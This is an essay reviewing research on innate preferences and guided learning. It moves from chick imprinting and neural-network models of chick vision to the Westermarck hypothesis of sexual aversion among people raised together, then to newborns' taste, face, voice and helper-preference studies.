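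All these cues are more common in animals than in leaves or stones, but they don't distinguish a mother from other animals. McCabe notes that researchers still need to establish how far such cues lead to attachment rather than, for instance, attempts to catch prey. Approaching an object isn't enough to show attachment, because chicks also approach food.

The preoptic area, which in mice contains circuits for mating, parenting and seeking company, may contribute to the attraction. In chicks, this area and the nearby septum were more active when the chick saw a living chick than when it saw a rotating model of one. Both areas also responded more to an object that changed speed than to one moving steadily. This fits Byrnes's proposal that innate detectors lie mainly outside the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. But the researchers measured only which cells became active, so they didn't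 show that the attraction depends on these areas.

Innate attraction affects what chicks learn. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, chicks develop a stronger preference for a training object if it is a kind they spontaneously approach. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) found that chicks approached a stuffed fowl more than a red box during training, but that a gene associated with changes in brain connections was more active in chicks trained on the box, especially in the IMM. This may be because a chick has more to learn about an object with no innate appeal.

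Learning can also bring out an innate preference. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (2018), Miura, Aoki and colleagues trained chicks on a rotating red toy, then tested them with points of light that moved like a walking chick. Chicks that imprinted on the toy tended to develop a preference for the walking pattern. The toy doesn't move like an animal, so it can't have taught the chicks how animals walk. The training seems to have activated a preference that was already available.

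### What opens and closes the sensitive period

Chicks usually imprint within one to three days of hatching. The start of this sensitive period depends partly on how mature the embryo is, and the thyroid hormone T3 helps control it. T3 levels in the brain peak around hatching, then rise further during imprinting because blood vessels in the brain make more of an enzyme that converts another thyroid hormone, T4, into T3.

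A Japanese team reported in 2012 that blocking the enzyme impaired imprinting in one-day-old chicks. Chicks kept in the dark until day 4 could no longer imprint, but those that received T3 half an hour before training could do so on day 4 or day 6. Putting caffeine, dopamine, serotonin or testosterone into the IMM did not reopen the period, so T3 wasn't just making the chicks more alert. An injection on day 8 came too late, but chicks that had received T3 on day 1 or day 4 could still imprint on day 8, so the hormone has a lasting effect as well as an immediate one.

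The hormone also matters before hatching. *Hatching the Cleidoic Egg* describes chicks whose eggs received, about a week before hatching, a drug that reduces thyroid hormone. These chicks later had a weaker preference for the object they were trained on. Slower brain development in general could explain this, as could a change in the sensitive period.

Imprinting helps to end the sensitive period. Once a chick is attached to one object, it avoids unfamiliar ones and so spends less time learning about them. But its brain can still learn. In the Japanese experiments, chicks that had imprinted on day 1 learned a second object on day 4 more readily than chicks with no earlier training, and they didn't forget the first. Early imprinting or T3 also made chicks better at a later task that required pecking at the right colour.

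Chicks can switch their attachment, contrary to Lorenz's claim, but the original one tends to return. In one experiment, chicks that had imprinted on a green or blue ball reversed their preference after spending a long time with a ball of the other colour. Other researchers found that the original preference came back after chicks had spent three days alone. Bolhuis and Bateson showed that this happened whichever of two objects came first, so the chicks weren't just returning to the object with more innate appeal. A chick can also imprint on a third object after imprinting on a second.

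### Giving chicks and neural networks the same experience

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University studies how much of a chick's vision has to be built in. The researchers hatch chicks in darkness and raise them in chambers with screens that show a single virtual object. They then test whether the chicks recognise the object from new angles. For *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues recreated chambers like these in a video game engine, recorded what an agent moving through them would see, and trained artificial neural networks on the images.

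Some of these networks are transformers, the type also used in chatbots, and start without built-in assumptions about how images are organised. They learn to give similar internal descriptions to images that appear close together in time and different ones to images further apart. Successive images usually show the same object, so the network can learn to recognise it from several angles without labels.

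Wood reports in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge* that networks trained this way develop the same object recognition skills as chicks. The networks also seem to share some of the chicks' failures. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* found that chicks recognised virtual objects with surfaces but not line drawings of them, and later work by Wood's group found a similar pattern in transformers.

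In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) modelled visual development before hatching. They trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to the angles of edges, while later layers began to group objects by shape instead of colour and responded to larger parts of the image. None of this happened when they scrambled the order of the images.

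The experiment doesn't justify Pandey and colleagues' broad conclusion that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. The networks needed smoothly moving waves and a rule for learning from them, and in a chick, genes guide the development of both. The experiment is better evidence for Byrnes's suggestion that an animal can learn prespecified content from activity in its own retina. It didn't test whether this activity could also produce an attraction to faces or walking animals.

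Recognising an object also differs from wanting to be near it. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) gave artificial agents intrinsic motivation, a reward that an agent generates for itself rather than receives for completing a task. Raised in a virtual chamber with one object, the agents developed a rudimentary form of imprinting. But identical agents in the same surroundings came to recognise objects in very different ways, while most chicks developed the ability to recognise their object from new angles. The researchers concluded that a large gap remained between the agents and chicks.

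Wood argues that imprinting can develop without innate social knowledge. The agents' behavior suggests that a learner may not need a built-in picture of its mother, but the researchers still had to give the agents a source of reward. A chick may likewise need an innate drive, even if it learns everything about the object of that drive. The agents' behavior also doesn't explain why untrained chicks prefer a stuffed fowl to a box.

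*Woods new preprint on object permanence* discusses another experiment from Wood's laboratory, which suggests that some of a chick's expectations persist despite contrary experience. The chicks grew up seeing an object that jumped to a different place whenever it was out of sight, but they behaved as if a hidden object stays where it disappeared. A learner that simply adapted to what it saw should have come to expect the jumps. The chicks must have acquired their expectation before they saw the object, perhaps by learning inside the egg.

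### How a rough preference can guide learning

The innate preferences for faces and animal-like movement are rough, but they make a chick more likely to look at its mother than at a stone. The chick then learns the details of her appearance, and T3 helps to ensure that most of this learning happens while she is likely to be close by. A chick can therefore become attached to one particular hen without having her appearance encoded in its genome. McCabe points out that a more exact innate preference might even be harmful, because a chick that could follow only one individual would have nobody to follow if that individual were missing. The disadvantage of relying on learning is that a chick can become attached to a red box if a researcher shows it one at the right time.

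Song learning in some birds works in a similar way. Peter Marler and colleagues found that young white-crowned sparrows learned mainly their own species' song when they heard recordings of several species. A whistle at the start of the song helps them select it, and they will learn phrases from other species if the same whistle comes first. Recordings work best in roughly the birds' first two months, although a live tutor can teach them later. It isn't clear whether thyroid hormone controls this period too. *Sex Differences in Brain Thyroid Hormone Levels during Early Post-Hatching Development* found that levels differ between male and female zebra finches. Only the males sing, but the difference in levels doesn't show that the hormone determines when they learn.

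Research on imprinting also influenced the psychiatrist John Bowlby, who proposed in the 1950s and 1960s that human babies have an innate tendency to become attached to the people who care for them. Research on chicks later led to a similar two-part theory of face recognition, in which newborns' attention to faces helps them learn individual faces. Unlike imprinting, human attachment takes months to develop, and a baby often becomes attached to several people. Caregivers also feed, touch and comfort babies from the start, so researchers can't easily tell whether exposure alone would produce attachment.

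The human evidence is also weaker because nobody can raise babies in the dark or remove part of their brains to separate an innate preference from a learned one. Researchers have not found a hormone that opens a sensitive period for human attachment as T3 does for imprinting. The closest thing to a deprivation experiment comes from Romanian orphanages. In a trial that began in 2001, researchers randomly assigned some children to foster families. These children were more likely to develop secure attachments than those who stayed in institutions, especially if they moved before about age two. Age therefore seems to matter, but the orphanages also deprived children of conversation, play and individual attention, which makes a sensitive period for attachment hard to isolate. Many children adopted after infancy become attached to their new parents, so any such period must be much longer and less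 strict than a chick's.

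## Sexual aversion between people raised together

In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to sex with one another. Most children who grow up together are siblings, and the offspring of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Natural selection could therefore have favoured the aversion. Westermarck didn't think people could instinctively recognise relatives as such, so his hypothesis predicts that unrelated children who share a home will develop the aversion too. Researchers have tested the hypothesis mainly by studying unrelated people who were raised together.

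Westermarck also thought that this aversion gave rise to the incest taboo. The anthropologist James Frazer objected in 1910 that a deep instinct wouldn't need a law to reinforce it. He pointed out that no law orders people to eat or forbids them to put their hands in a fire, and inferred that societies forbid incest because people are inclined to commit it. Sigmund Freud took up the objection. According to *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009), he believed that people express disgust at incest to conceal a repressed attraction.

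Westermarck replied that the law also forbids people to kill their parents, which doesn't prove that many people want to. An aversion can be natural and still vary in strength, and some people may never acquire it. This answers Frazer's objection, but it doesn't show that the taboo came from the aversion. Even the anthropologist Arthur Wolf, one of Westermarck's strongest supporters, argues in *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos* that biological explanations of avoidance have failed to explain why the taboo is universal. Freud's alternative is no better supported. Shor and Simchai reject much of Westermarck's theory, but they agree that neither Freud nor his followers produced convincing evidence that people prefer relatives as sexual partners.

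### Brides adopted as children

Wolf began studying marriage in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s. Parents there arranged two kinds of marriage. In a "major" marriage, the bride and groom first met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, a family adopted a young girl and raised her alongside the son she would later marry. If Westermarck was right, couples in minor marriages should have found each other less attractive, even though their families wanted the marriage.

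Wolf examined more than 14,000 marriages. Shor and Simchai report that couples in major marriages had 25% more children than couples in minor marriages, who divorced at 2.5 times the rate. The younger the bride had been when she was adopted into the family, the fewer children the couple tended to have and the more likely they were to divorce. Both tendencies were stronger if she had arrived before the age of three.

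Critics have offered other explanations, several of which appear in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015). Minor marriages had low status and attracted ridicule. Families often treated adopted girls harshly and favoured their sons, so a bride might have resented her husband for reasons unrelated to sex. Low status can't easily explain the effect of age at adoption, because every bride in that comparison was in a minor marriage, but mistreatment might, since a girl adopted as a baby would have endured it for longer.

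Dwight Read suggested another possibility, that the couple may have felt they were breaking the incest taboo. The families raised the two children as brother and sister and told them otherwise only around the time of the marriage. Wolf considered and rejected several social explanations, but mistreatment and the taboo are both hard to rule out, because their effects would also be greatest in girls adopted early.

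Fertility and divorce are also indirect measures of desire. Shor and Simchai point out that couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average. They conclude that growing up together at most reduces attraction, and that Wolf had no grounds for speaking of aversion. The number of children isn't conclusive either way, since couples may have children because their families expect it, even without much desire for each other.

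The anthropologist Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village in the 1970s. Some men there married their father's brother's daughter, with whom they had often grown up on close and joking terms. These marriages produced 23% fewer children than other marriages and were four times as likely to end in divorce. McCabe's abstract, reproduced in *Incest Avoidance*, an entry in PsychTable's online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, compares these couples with other married first cousins. Those couples were just as closely related, so inbreeding is a less likely explanation for the lower fertility. The study was small, and McCabe described it as preliminary.

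### Children who shared a house on the kibbutz

Kibbutzim are collective communities in Israel. Until about the 1980s, most raised children in groups of roughly the same age, typically with about 15 children each. The children ate, bathed and slept in a communal house under the care of a trained caregiver, and saw their parents for two to four hours each afternoon. They were unrelated but lived more closely together than many siblings do.

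In a study published in 1971, Joseph Shepher examined the marriages of 2,769 couples from 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 of the couples came from the same peer group, and none of these had been together throughout their first six years. In his abstract, Shepher reported no marriages within a peer group, presumably because he didn't count couples who had joined the same group late. In one kibbutz, he studied all 65 adolescents and adults of the second generation and found no sexual relationships within a peer group. He concluded that children go through "negative imprinting", which is complete by age six.

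It is hard to say how many marriages between peers Shepher should have expected. He estimated that they would make up about 4% of marriages in small groups. If that rate applied to all 2,769 couples, there would have been about 110 such marriages, far more than the actual 14. But John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985 and argued that the actual number was close to what chance would produce, given the number of other available partners. Most kibbutz members served in the army after school and didn't marry very young, so they had plenty of time to meet people from elsewhere.

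Shepher also claimed that avoidance was entirely voluntary and that parents favoured marriages between peers. His evidence for the second claim was one joking remark by a parent. Other researchers who studied the kibbutzim in the 1950s and 1960s described strong disapproval of sexual relationships among young people, and some said it applied especially to members of the same group. In this respect the kibbutz is a poorer test than Taiwan, where the families wanted the couple to marry.

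In 2006, Shor and Simchai tried to measure attraction more directly by interviewing 60 people from 22 kibbutzim, all of whom had spent at least their first six years in the communal system. A third remembered being strongly attracted to at least one peer, and another 20% remembered a moderate attraction. About 43% said they had been indifferent. Only two, both women, reported aversion. Few had acted on an attraction, and half of all interviewees mentioned not wanting to damage the group. Shor and Simchai argue that people in a close group they can't leave suppress such feelings because a failed romance would hurt everyone.

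These results count against the claim that growing up together reliably produces aversion, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it reduces attraction. The average interviewee had about six peers of the opposite sex, and being attracted to any one of them counted as attraction. If interviewees had an independent 12% chance of being attracted to each peer, the probability of being attracted to at least one of six would be 1 − 0.88⁶, or about 54%, which is almost exactly the share that Shor and Simchai found. Without knowing how often the same people were attracted to outsiders, we can't tell whether 12% would be unusually low.

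Other researchers have objected that interviewees might have exaggerated their attraction to please the interviewer. Shor and Simchai think people were more likely to under-report it, because kibbutz society disapproved. Alexandra Maryanski and colleagues proposed that the younger interviewees did not have a traditional kibbutz childhood, since many kibbutzim had begun to let children sleep at home. In *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), Shor and Simchai replied that they had excluded anyone who grew up that way. They accept that familiarity may dull attraction, but attribute this to habituation, a general loss of interest in what is always there.

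In 2012 Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel published anonymous surveys of 49 people raised on kibbutzim. Men who had lived longer with a female peer tended to find the idea of sex with her less appealing, as Westermarck would predict, but women who had lived longer with a male peer tended to find the idea more appealing. On a scale from −10 (strong aversion) to 10 (strong attraction), men's scores averaged about −2 and −1.4 in the two samples, with wide variation. Shor notes that the survey asked adults about their present feelings, which marriage or aging might have changed since adolescence.

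One result from the same survey is hard to explain with Westermarck's hypothesis. Participants rated the morality of various acts from 1, the most wrong, to 10, the least. Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.8, while sex between kibbutz classmates averaged 8.9. Kibbutz children spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings, so time together can't explain the difference. Shor attributes it to the incest taboo, which was as strong on the kibbutz as elsewhere. Lieberman and Lobel suspected that participants condemned sibling incest so strongly in part to seem normal, which would also mean that social norms affected the answers.

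### Two cues to who is a sibling

Westermarck's rule uses only one cue, how closely two people lived together as children. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain uses two cues to estimate how closely related each familiar person is. The first is maternal perinatal association, which means seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. The second is the number of years two children live together while their parents look after them. Under this proposal, a high estimate makes someone more willing to help the other person and more averse to sex with them.

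An older and a younger sibling have to rely on different cues. Suppose Anna is five when her brother Ben is born. She sees their mother nurse him, which for most of human history was excellent evidence that he was her brother. Ben can't have seen Anna as a newborn, so his estimate of how likely she is to be his sister has to rise gradually with the years they live together. With invented numbers, a child's estimate might be 1 for anyone they see their mother nurse, and otherwise the years of shared childhood divided by 18. Ben's estimate for Anna would then be about 0.3 when he was five and 0.7 when he was 13. Anna's estimate for Ben would be 1 from the start and wouldn't change with more years together.

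Lieberman and colleagues tested these predictions in surveys of more than 600 people. They asked how often participants helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other people. Participants who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn tended to help more, feel more disgust and disapprove more strongly of incest the longer they had lived with the sibling. Among those who had seen this care, helpfulness and aversion were high however long they had lived together.

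The two cues overlap, because a child who sees a sibling as a newborn usually goes on to live with them for many years. The researchers therefore calculated how well each cue predicted helpfulness once they had allowed for the other. Among 128 pairs in which the participant was the older sibling, the correlation with helpfulness was 0.32 for the maternal cue and 0.24 for years together, and the correlation between the two cues was 0.66. The partial correlation for the maternal cue subtracts the part of its association that years together could account for:

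(0.32 − 0.24 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.24²)(1 − 0.66²)) ≈ 0.22

The same calculation for years together gives only 0.04. The maternal cue therefore provided most of the information, as the theory predicts. However, 84% of the older siblings had seen that cue, and most of them had probably lived with the younger child since birth. With so little variation, an effect of years together would have been hard to detect.

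Among younger siblings, moral disapproval of incest rose with the years they had lived with an opposite-sex sibling, but not with a same-sex sibling. This difference is harder to explain by family background, because if people from stable or traditional families disapproved of incest more, the sibling's sex shouldn't have mattered. However, the same-sex comparison included only 30 people, and *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016), which also had a small sample, reports the reverse, with disgust related to years spent with a same-sex sibling.

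Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, found that the number of years children had lived together predicted their opposition to incest, even when they were not genetically related. Participants' beliefs about their relatedness made no difference once the researchers had allowed for years together, which is evidence against the idea that the aversion depends on being told who one's siblings are. Because the effect also held for unrelated children, it is unlikely that people detect siblings mainly by comparing their smell or appearance with their own.

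Habituation could explain a loss of sexual interest without any estimate of kinship, and people might become more helpful to a sibling simply from sharing more of their lives. Lieberman and colleagues argue against these separate explanations because the maternal cue changed the effect of years together on both helpfulness and aversion. If each cue influenced behaviour independently, their effects should have added up. This argument is reasonable, but more years together would also stop adding to an effect that was already near its maximum.

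A caregiver looked after kibbutz children, so they did not see their own mothers caring for their peers as babies. Some supporters of the theory think the lack of this cue explains why the peers felt so little sexual aversion to each other. Shor objects that the same children felt a strong aversion to their biological siblings, even though they had rarely seen those siblings with their mother as babies. He allows that a child might have detected traces of breastfeeding on the mother, perhaps by smell, but nobody has shown this.

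### Whether there is a sensitive period

If the effect resembles imprinting, it should have a sensitive period, as attachment does in chicks. Shepher placed the end of this period at age six and Wolf at about three. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) points out that 12 of Shepher's 14 couples had shared a group only after age three, so Shepher's data fit either limit. Lieberman and colleagues doubt that a sensitive period exists. In their surveys, the total number of years together predicted aversion better than the age at which two children began living together. They suggest that the maternal cue misled earlier researchers, because it depends on being present from the sibling's birth.

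Luo asked 322 Chinese university students, whose only sibling was of the opposite sex, how they felt about a story in which an adult brother and sister had a sexual relationship. He reasoned that siblings close in age would have interacted more in their first three years. Among the 75 men who lacked the maternal cue, those within three years of their sister's age scored 9.9 for aversion on a scale of 2 to 14, compared with 7.2 for the rest. The difference remained after Luo allowed for total years together. He found nothing similar in women or in men who had the maternal cue. He had predicted this pattern, but it rests on one small subgroup, and the students were judging a story about other people.

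### Later tests in humans and other animals

Researchers have since repeated the survey of helpfulness in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Both cues again predicted how much people helped a sibling. Seeing one's father care for a newborn had no effect, which makes sense if a father's presence was historically weaker evidence of kinship. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to American students, but these surveys didn't test the theory's other half, which concerns sexual aversion.

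Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, examined behaviour instead of attitudes. They surveyed 1,863 adults, mostly in North America and Germany, and 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling. Contact was more common between half-siblings and step-siblings than between full siblings. People who had lived in closer proximity to their sibling as children were less likely to report contact, and the odds fell by about 17% for each step on the proximity scale. The maternal cue made no clear difference, even among older siblings.

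The association with proximity disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors, including disgust at sibling incest and sexual interest in the sibling. Controlling for these two could hide a real effect, because Westermarck's mechanism would work through them. A further analysis linked proximity to less sexual interest and, through it, to a slightly lower chance of contact. But about half of the incidents met the researchers' criteria for coercion, and the researchers counted contact regardless of who started it, so many of the incidents are poor evidence of the participant's own desires. The survey also relied on volunteers and their memories of childhood. Overall, it offers only weak support for a Westermarck effect and none for the maternal cue.

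Evolution can evidently produce a rule like Westermarck's, at least in other mammals, which can be tested without the complication of a taboo. In *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis* (2024), researchers paired females with males they had or had not grown up with. All the females paired with unfamiliar males had litters and none of those paired with familiar males did, whether or not the pair were related. *Multiple mechanisms for inbreeding avoidance used simultaneously in a wild ape* (2023) reports that gorillas mated about half as often if one had been in the other's group as an infant. Maternal relatives also mated less, but the researchers found no sign that gorillas detect kin by resemblance.

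### What the genome would have to specify

The human evidence is stronger for reduced attraction than for a general aversion, and social norms probably account for some of the difference between siblings and other people. If growing up together does have an effect of its own, the genome could specify a guided learning rule that makes people less attracted to anyone they lived with for long enough as children. It wouldn't need to encode what a brother looks like or what "sibling" means, because experience supplies the particular person. The effects appear mainly after puberty, when sexual motivation develops. Under this rule, an adopted child can become sexually unappealing to the rest of the household, but attraction would not be reduced between a brother and sister who first meet as adults.

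Lieberman and colleagues argue that the cues must be innate. To learn which signs predict kinship, a child would already need to know who was kin. Natural selection can solve this problem because, over many generations, it favours cues that correlated with relatedness. The argument applies to a system that estimates kinship, but habituation wouldn't need such cues.

The genome would also have to specify more for the maternal cue than for shared residence. To use years of shared residence, the brain only has to recognise a person and keep track of roughly how long they have been around. To use the maternal cue, it has to recognise that a particular woman is the child's mother, that the other person is a newborn, and that she is caring for it. Even the maternal cue would depend partly on experience, because a child, like a chick, has to learn who its mother is.

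## What newborns and infants prefer

A child must pay attention to its mother to learn who she is, and newborns pay more attention to people than to most other things. Some of their preferences seem to be innate, while others are learned in the womb. The largest test so far did not support researchers' claim that infants also prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones.

### Measuring preference without speech

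Researchers most often measure infants' preferences by tracking where they look, because even newborns can move their eyes. They show a baby two pictures or puppets and record how long it looks at each. But a baby may look longer at something because it is surprising or hard to make out, not because the baby likes it. Infants sometimes look longer at familiar things and sometimes at new ones, depending partly on how much time they have already had with the familiar one. In a habituation experiment, researchers repeat an event until the baby's attention drops to a set level, then change the event. If the baby looks longer again, it has noticed the change, but this doesn't show which version it prefers.

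Researchers can also measure how far a baby turns its head to follow something, but newborns tend to turn to the right, and an adult holding the baby can influence the movement without meaning to. Sucking gives better evidence that a baby wants something. A baby that changes its sucking rhythm on a dummy to hear a particular sound is working for that sound, much as chicks press a pedal to see a colour. But the task is demanding, and many newborns fall asleep or start crying before they finish.

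Reaching looks most like a choice, but babies can't reach reliably until they are about four or five months old, when they already have a lot of experience. They may also choose an object for its colour or the side it is on, so researchers have to vary both. Babies make facial expressions from birth, but a grimace could be a reflex without any feeling of disgust. An observer who knows what the baby has just tasted may also see the expression they expect.

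### Sweet and bitter

The best evidence for an innate human preference comes from taste. In the early 1970s, Jacob Steiner put drops of flavoured liquid on the tongues of newborns before their first feed. Sweet liquid made them relax their faces, lick their lips and suck, sometimes with a slight smile. They pursed their lips at sour liquid and gaped at bitter liquid, often pushing out the tongue. Steiner saw the same reactions in babies with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never forms. The reactions therefore don't require a cortex or any experience of milk.

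Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster later filmed 12 babies tasting liquids about two hours after birth and analysed their facial movements in detail. They also found different responses to sweet, sour and bitter tastes, but no distinctive response to salt. Other apes and many monkeys make similar faces at sweet and bitter tastes, so the reactions probably evolved long before humans did.

These expressions seem to reflect preferences, because newborns also drink more of a sugar solution the sweeter it is. Fetuses swallow amniotic fluid, which contains some sugar, so they might learn to like sweetness before birth. But familiarity with a weakly sweet fluid wouldn't easily explain why newborns prefer much sweeter ones, or why they reject bitter ones.

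Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren separated innate from learned reactions in rats by cutting the connections between the forebrain and the brainstem. The rats still swallowed sweet liquids and rejected bitter ones. But unlike normal rats, they didn't learn to avoid a taste that was followed by illness. The brainstem can evidently produce the innate reactions on its own, but learning this kind of aversion seems to require the forebrain.

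Newborns are more or less indifferent to salt, but at around four months many babies begin to prefer mildly salty water to plain water. Breast milk contains little salt, so the change is probably due more to maturation than to learning.

### Faces

In 1975 Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu tested 40 newborns whose median age was nine minutes. They slowly moved a head-shaped card to one side of each baby. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a card with a simple drawing of a face than one with scrambled features, and they followed a blank card least. In 1991 Mark Johnson and his colleagues broadly confirmed the result and found that this tendency to follow faces fades between four and six weeks of age.

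John Morton and Johnson proposed that two systems are involved. An innate system outside the cortex makes newborns turn towards anything that looks roughly like a face. A second system, mainly in the cortex, learns from the faces infants see and gradually takes over, which would explain the fading. The superior colliculus in the brainstem is the leading candidate for the first system. *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* (Leopold and Averbeck, 2021) cites the discovery of cells in the superior colliculus of adult macaques that respond very quickly and selectively to face-like patterns.

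Francesca Simion and colleagues found further evidence for this route by testing newborns with one eye covered. The superior colliculus receives more input from the outer part of each eye's field of view than from the part nearer the nose, and the newborns preferred face-like patterns only when the patterns appeared in the outer part. But this evidence is indirect, and so is the evidence from macaques, which had years of experience with faces.

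Simion's group also found that newborns preferred patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the patterns looked nothing like a face. Newborns preferred an upright photograph of a face to an upside-down one, but not to one with scrambled features that were still mostly near the top. A general preference for top-heavy patterns could therefore explain much of their attraction to faces, and the innate system may not detect faces specifically.

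Contrast matters as well as the arrangement of the features. In 2005 Teresa Farroni and colleagues found that newborns preferred an upright face-like pattern when it had dark features on a light background, but not when it had light features on a dark background. Eyes and mouths usually look darker than the skin around them, so this result fits a face detector better than a preference for top-heavy patterns alone. But a preference for top-heavy patterns combined with one for dark shapes on a light background might produce the same result.

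Both explanations require the genome to specify something that attracts newborns to faces, but they differ in how much it must specify. Most of the top-heavy patterns with dark features that a newborn sees up close are faces, so a crude preference would usually work, as it does for chicks.

Experience before birth is also hard to rule out. In 2017 Vincent Reid and colleagues shone three dots of light through the abdomens of women in late pregnancy. The fetuses turned their heads more often towards dots arranged like two eyes and a mouth than towards the same pattern upside down. This would be strong evidence for an innate preference, since the fetuses can't have seen a face, but critics doubted that the pattern would have stayed clear after passing through the mother's tissue.

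Babies have to learn individual faces, and they learn their mother's within hours or days of birth. In an experiment published in 2005, F. Z. Sai found that newborns preferred their mother's face to a stranger's only if their mother had spoken to them since birth. Her voice, which they already knew, seems to have helped them learn her face.

### What babies learn before birth

Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer showed in 1980 that newborns prefer their mother's voice. They tested ten babies less than three days old, who had spent at most about 12 hours with their mothers. Newborns suck in bursts separated by pauses. For half of the babies, pausing longer than usual turned on a recording of their mother reading a children's story, and pausing for less time than usual turned on another woman reading it. The researchers reversed the rule for the other half. Eight of the ten babies adjusted their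 pauses in the way that turned on their mother's voice.

A result of eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so it is not very strong evidence on its own. DeCasper and Melanie Spence later found much clearer evidence of learning in the womb. They asked women to read a particular story aloud every day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. After birth, the babies sucked in the pattern that played this story rather than a new one, even when another woman read both. The babies must have learned this preference, because the genome could not specify a particular children's book.

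Other work found that newborns did not prefer their father's voice, which they would have heard less clearly in the womb, and that two-day-olds preferred recordings in their mother's language to those in a foreign one. Newborns therefore learn to like their mother's voice before birth, just as Gottlieb's ducklings learned to like the calls they heard inside the egg. The genome may still contribute a tendency to like familiar voices.

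Babies also learn flavours in the womb. In a 2001 study, Julie Mennella and colleagues asked one group of women to drink carrot juice during the last three months of pregnancy, another to drink it while breastfeeding, and a third to drink only water. When the babies began to eat cereal, those in the first two groups made fewer negative faces at carrot-flavoured cereal than at plain. The babies whose mothers drank only water did not show this difference. Flavours from the mother's food can evidently reach a baby through both amniotic fluid and milk.

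Fetuses may already react to these flavours. In 2022 Beyza Ustun and colleagues gave women capsules of powdered carrot or kale at 32 and 36 weeks of pregnancy and watched the fetuses with ultrasound. About half an hour later, fetuses in the carrot group more often made a face that resembled laughter, while those in the kale group more often made one that resembled crying. The difference suggests that they could detect the flavours, and the reaction to kale may be an early form of the newborn's rejection of bitter tastes. It doesn't mean that the fetuses were happy or upset, because they make many such movements spontaneously.

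In a smaller follow-up, some of the mothers kept taking the capsules until birth. About three weeks later, their babies responded less negatively to the smell of the vegetable they had encountered in the womb. This suggests that an innate dislike can begin to weaken before a baby eats solid food, though the sample was small.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants prefer characters who help others. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from behind, and another pushed it back down. The infants could then reach for either character. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. When the characters pushed an object that had no eyes and didn't move by itself, infants showed no such preference.

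If infants chose at random, 14 or more out of 16 would pick the helper only about 0.2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the original result. But the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and infants may have chosen the helper because they liked the bouncing and associated it with the helper. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Damian Scarf and colleagues tested this by having the climber bounce at the bottom of the hill instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down. Infants then tended to choose the hinderer.

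Scarf and colleagues argued that similarly eye-catching events could explain infants' choices in other helper experiments. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version were loose, so it didn't seem to be looking up the hill. Infants might therefore not have known what the climber was trying to do, which they would need to know to tell who was helping it. In her own experiment, infants preferred the helper when the climber's eyes pointed up the hill, but not when they were loose.

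Other laboratories did not reliably find the preference. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) twice repeated an experiment in which one puppet helps another open a box and a third slams the lid. In the original experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but neither repetition found a reliable preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. With only 32 infants, though, a study could easily miss a real preference of 60% or 65%.

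The ManyBabies consortium, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, tested many more infants. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, reported the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). The 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and 567 provided usable data. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. Of those who saw an inanimate object instead, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

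About 380 of the infants saw the climber, so the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points either way. This rules out a preference close to the original 93%, but not a small one, such as 53%. The infants watched the hill scene on video rather than live, which may have made it harder to follow. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), a review of the consortium's first decade, concludes that some findings in infant research replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples can't overcome all the limitations of the methods. The number of unusable tests in the hill experiment illustrates one of these limitations.

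Infants may still prefer helpers in other situations. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 infants over video calls. The infants watched one puppet return a ball that another had dropped and a third puppet take it away, and later looked more at the helper. The evidence for a preference was mixed when a character acted inconsistently once after four consistent acts, and there was no evidence of one when the inconsistent act came first.

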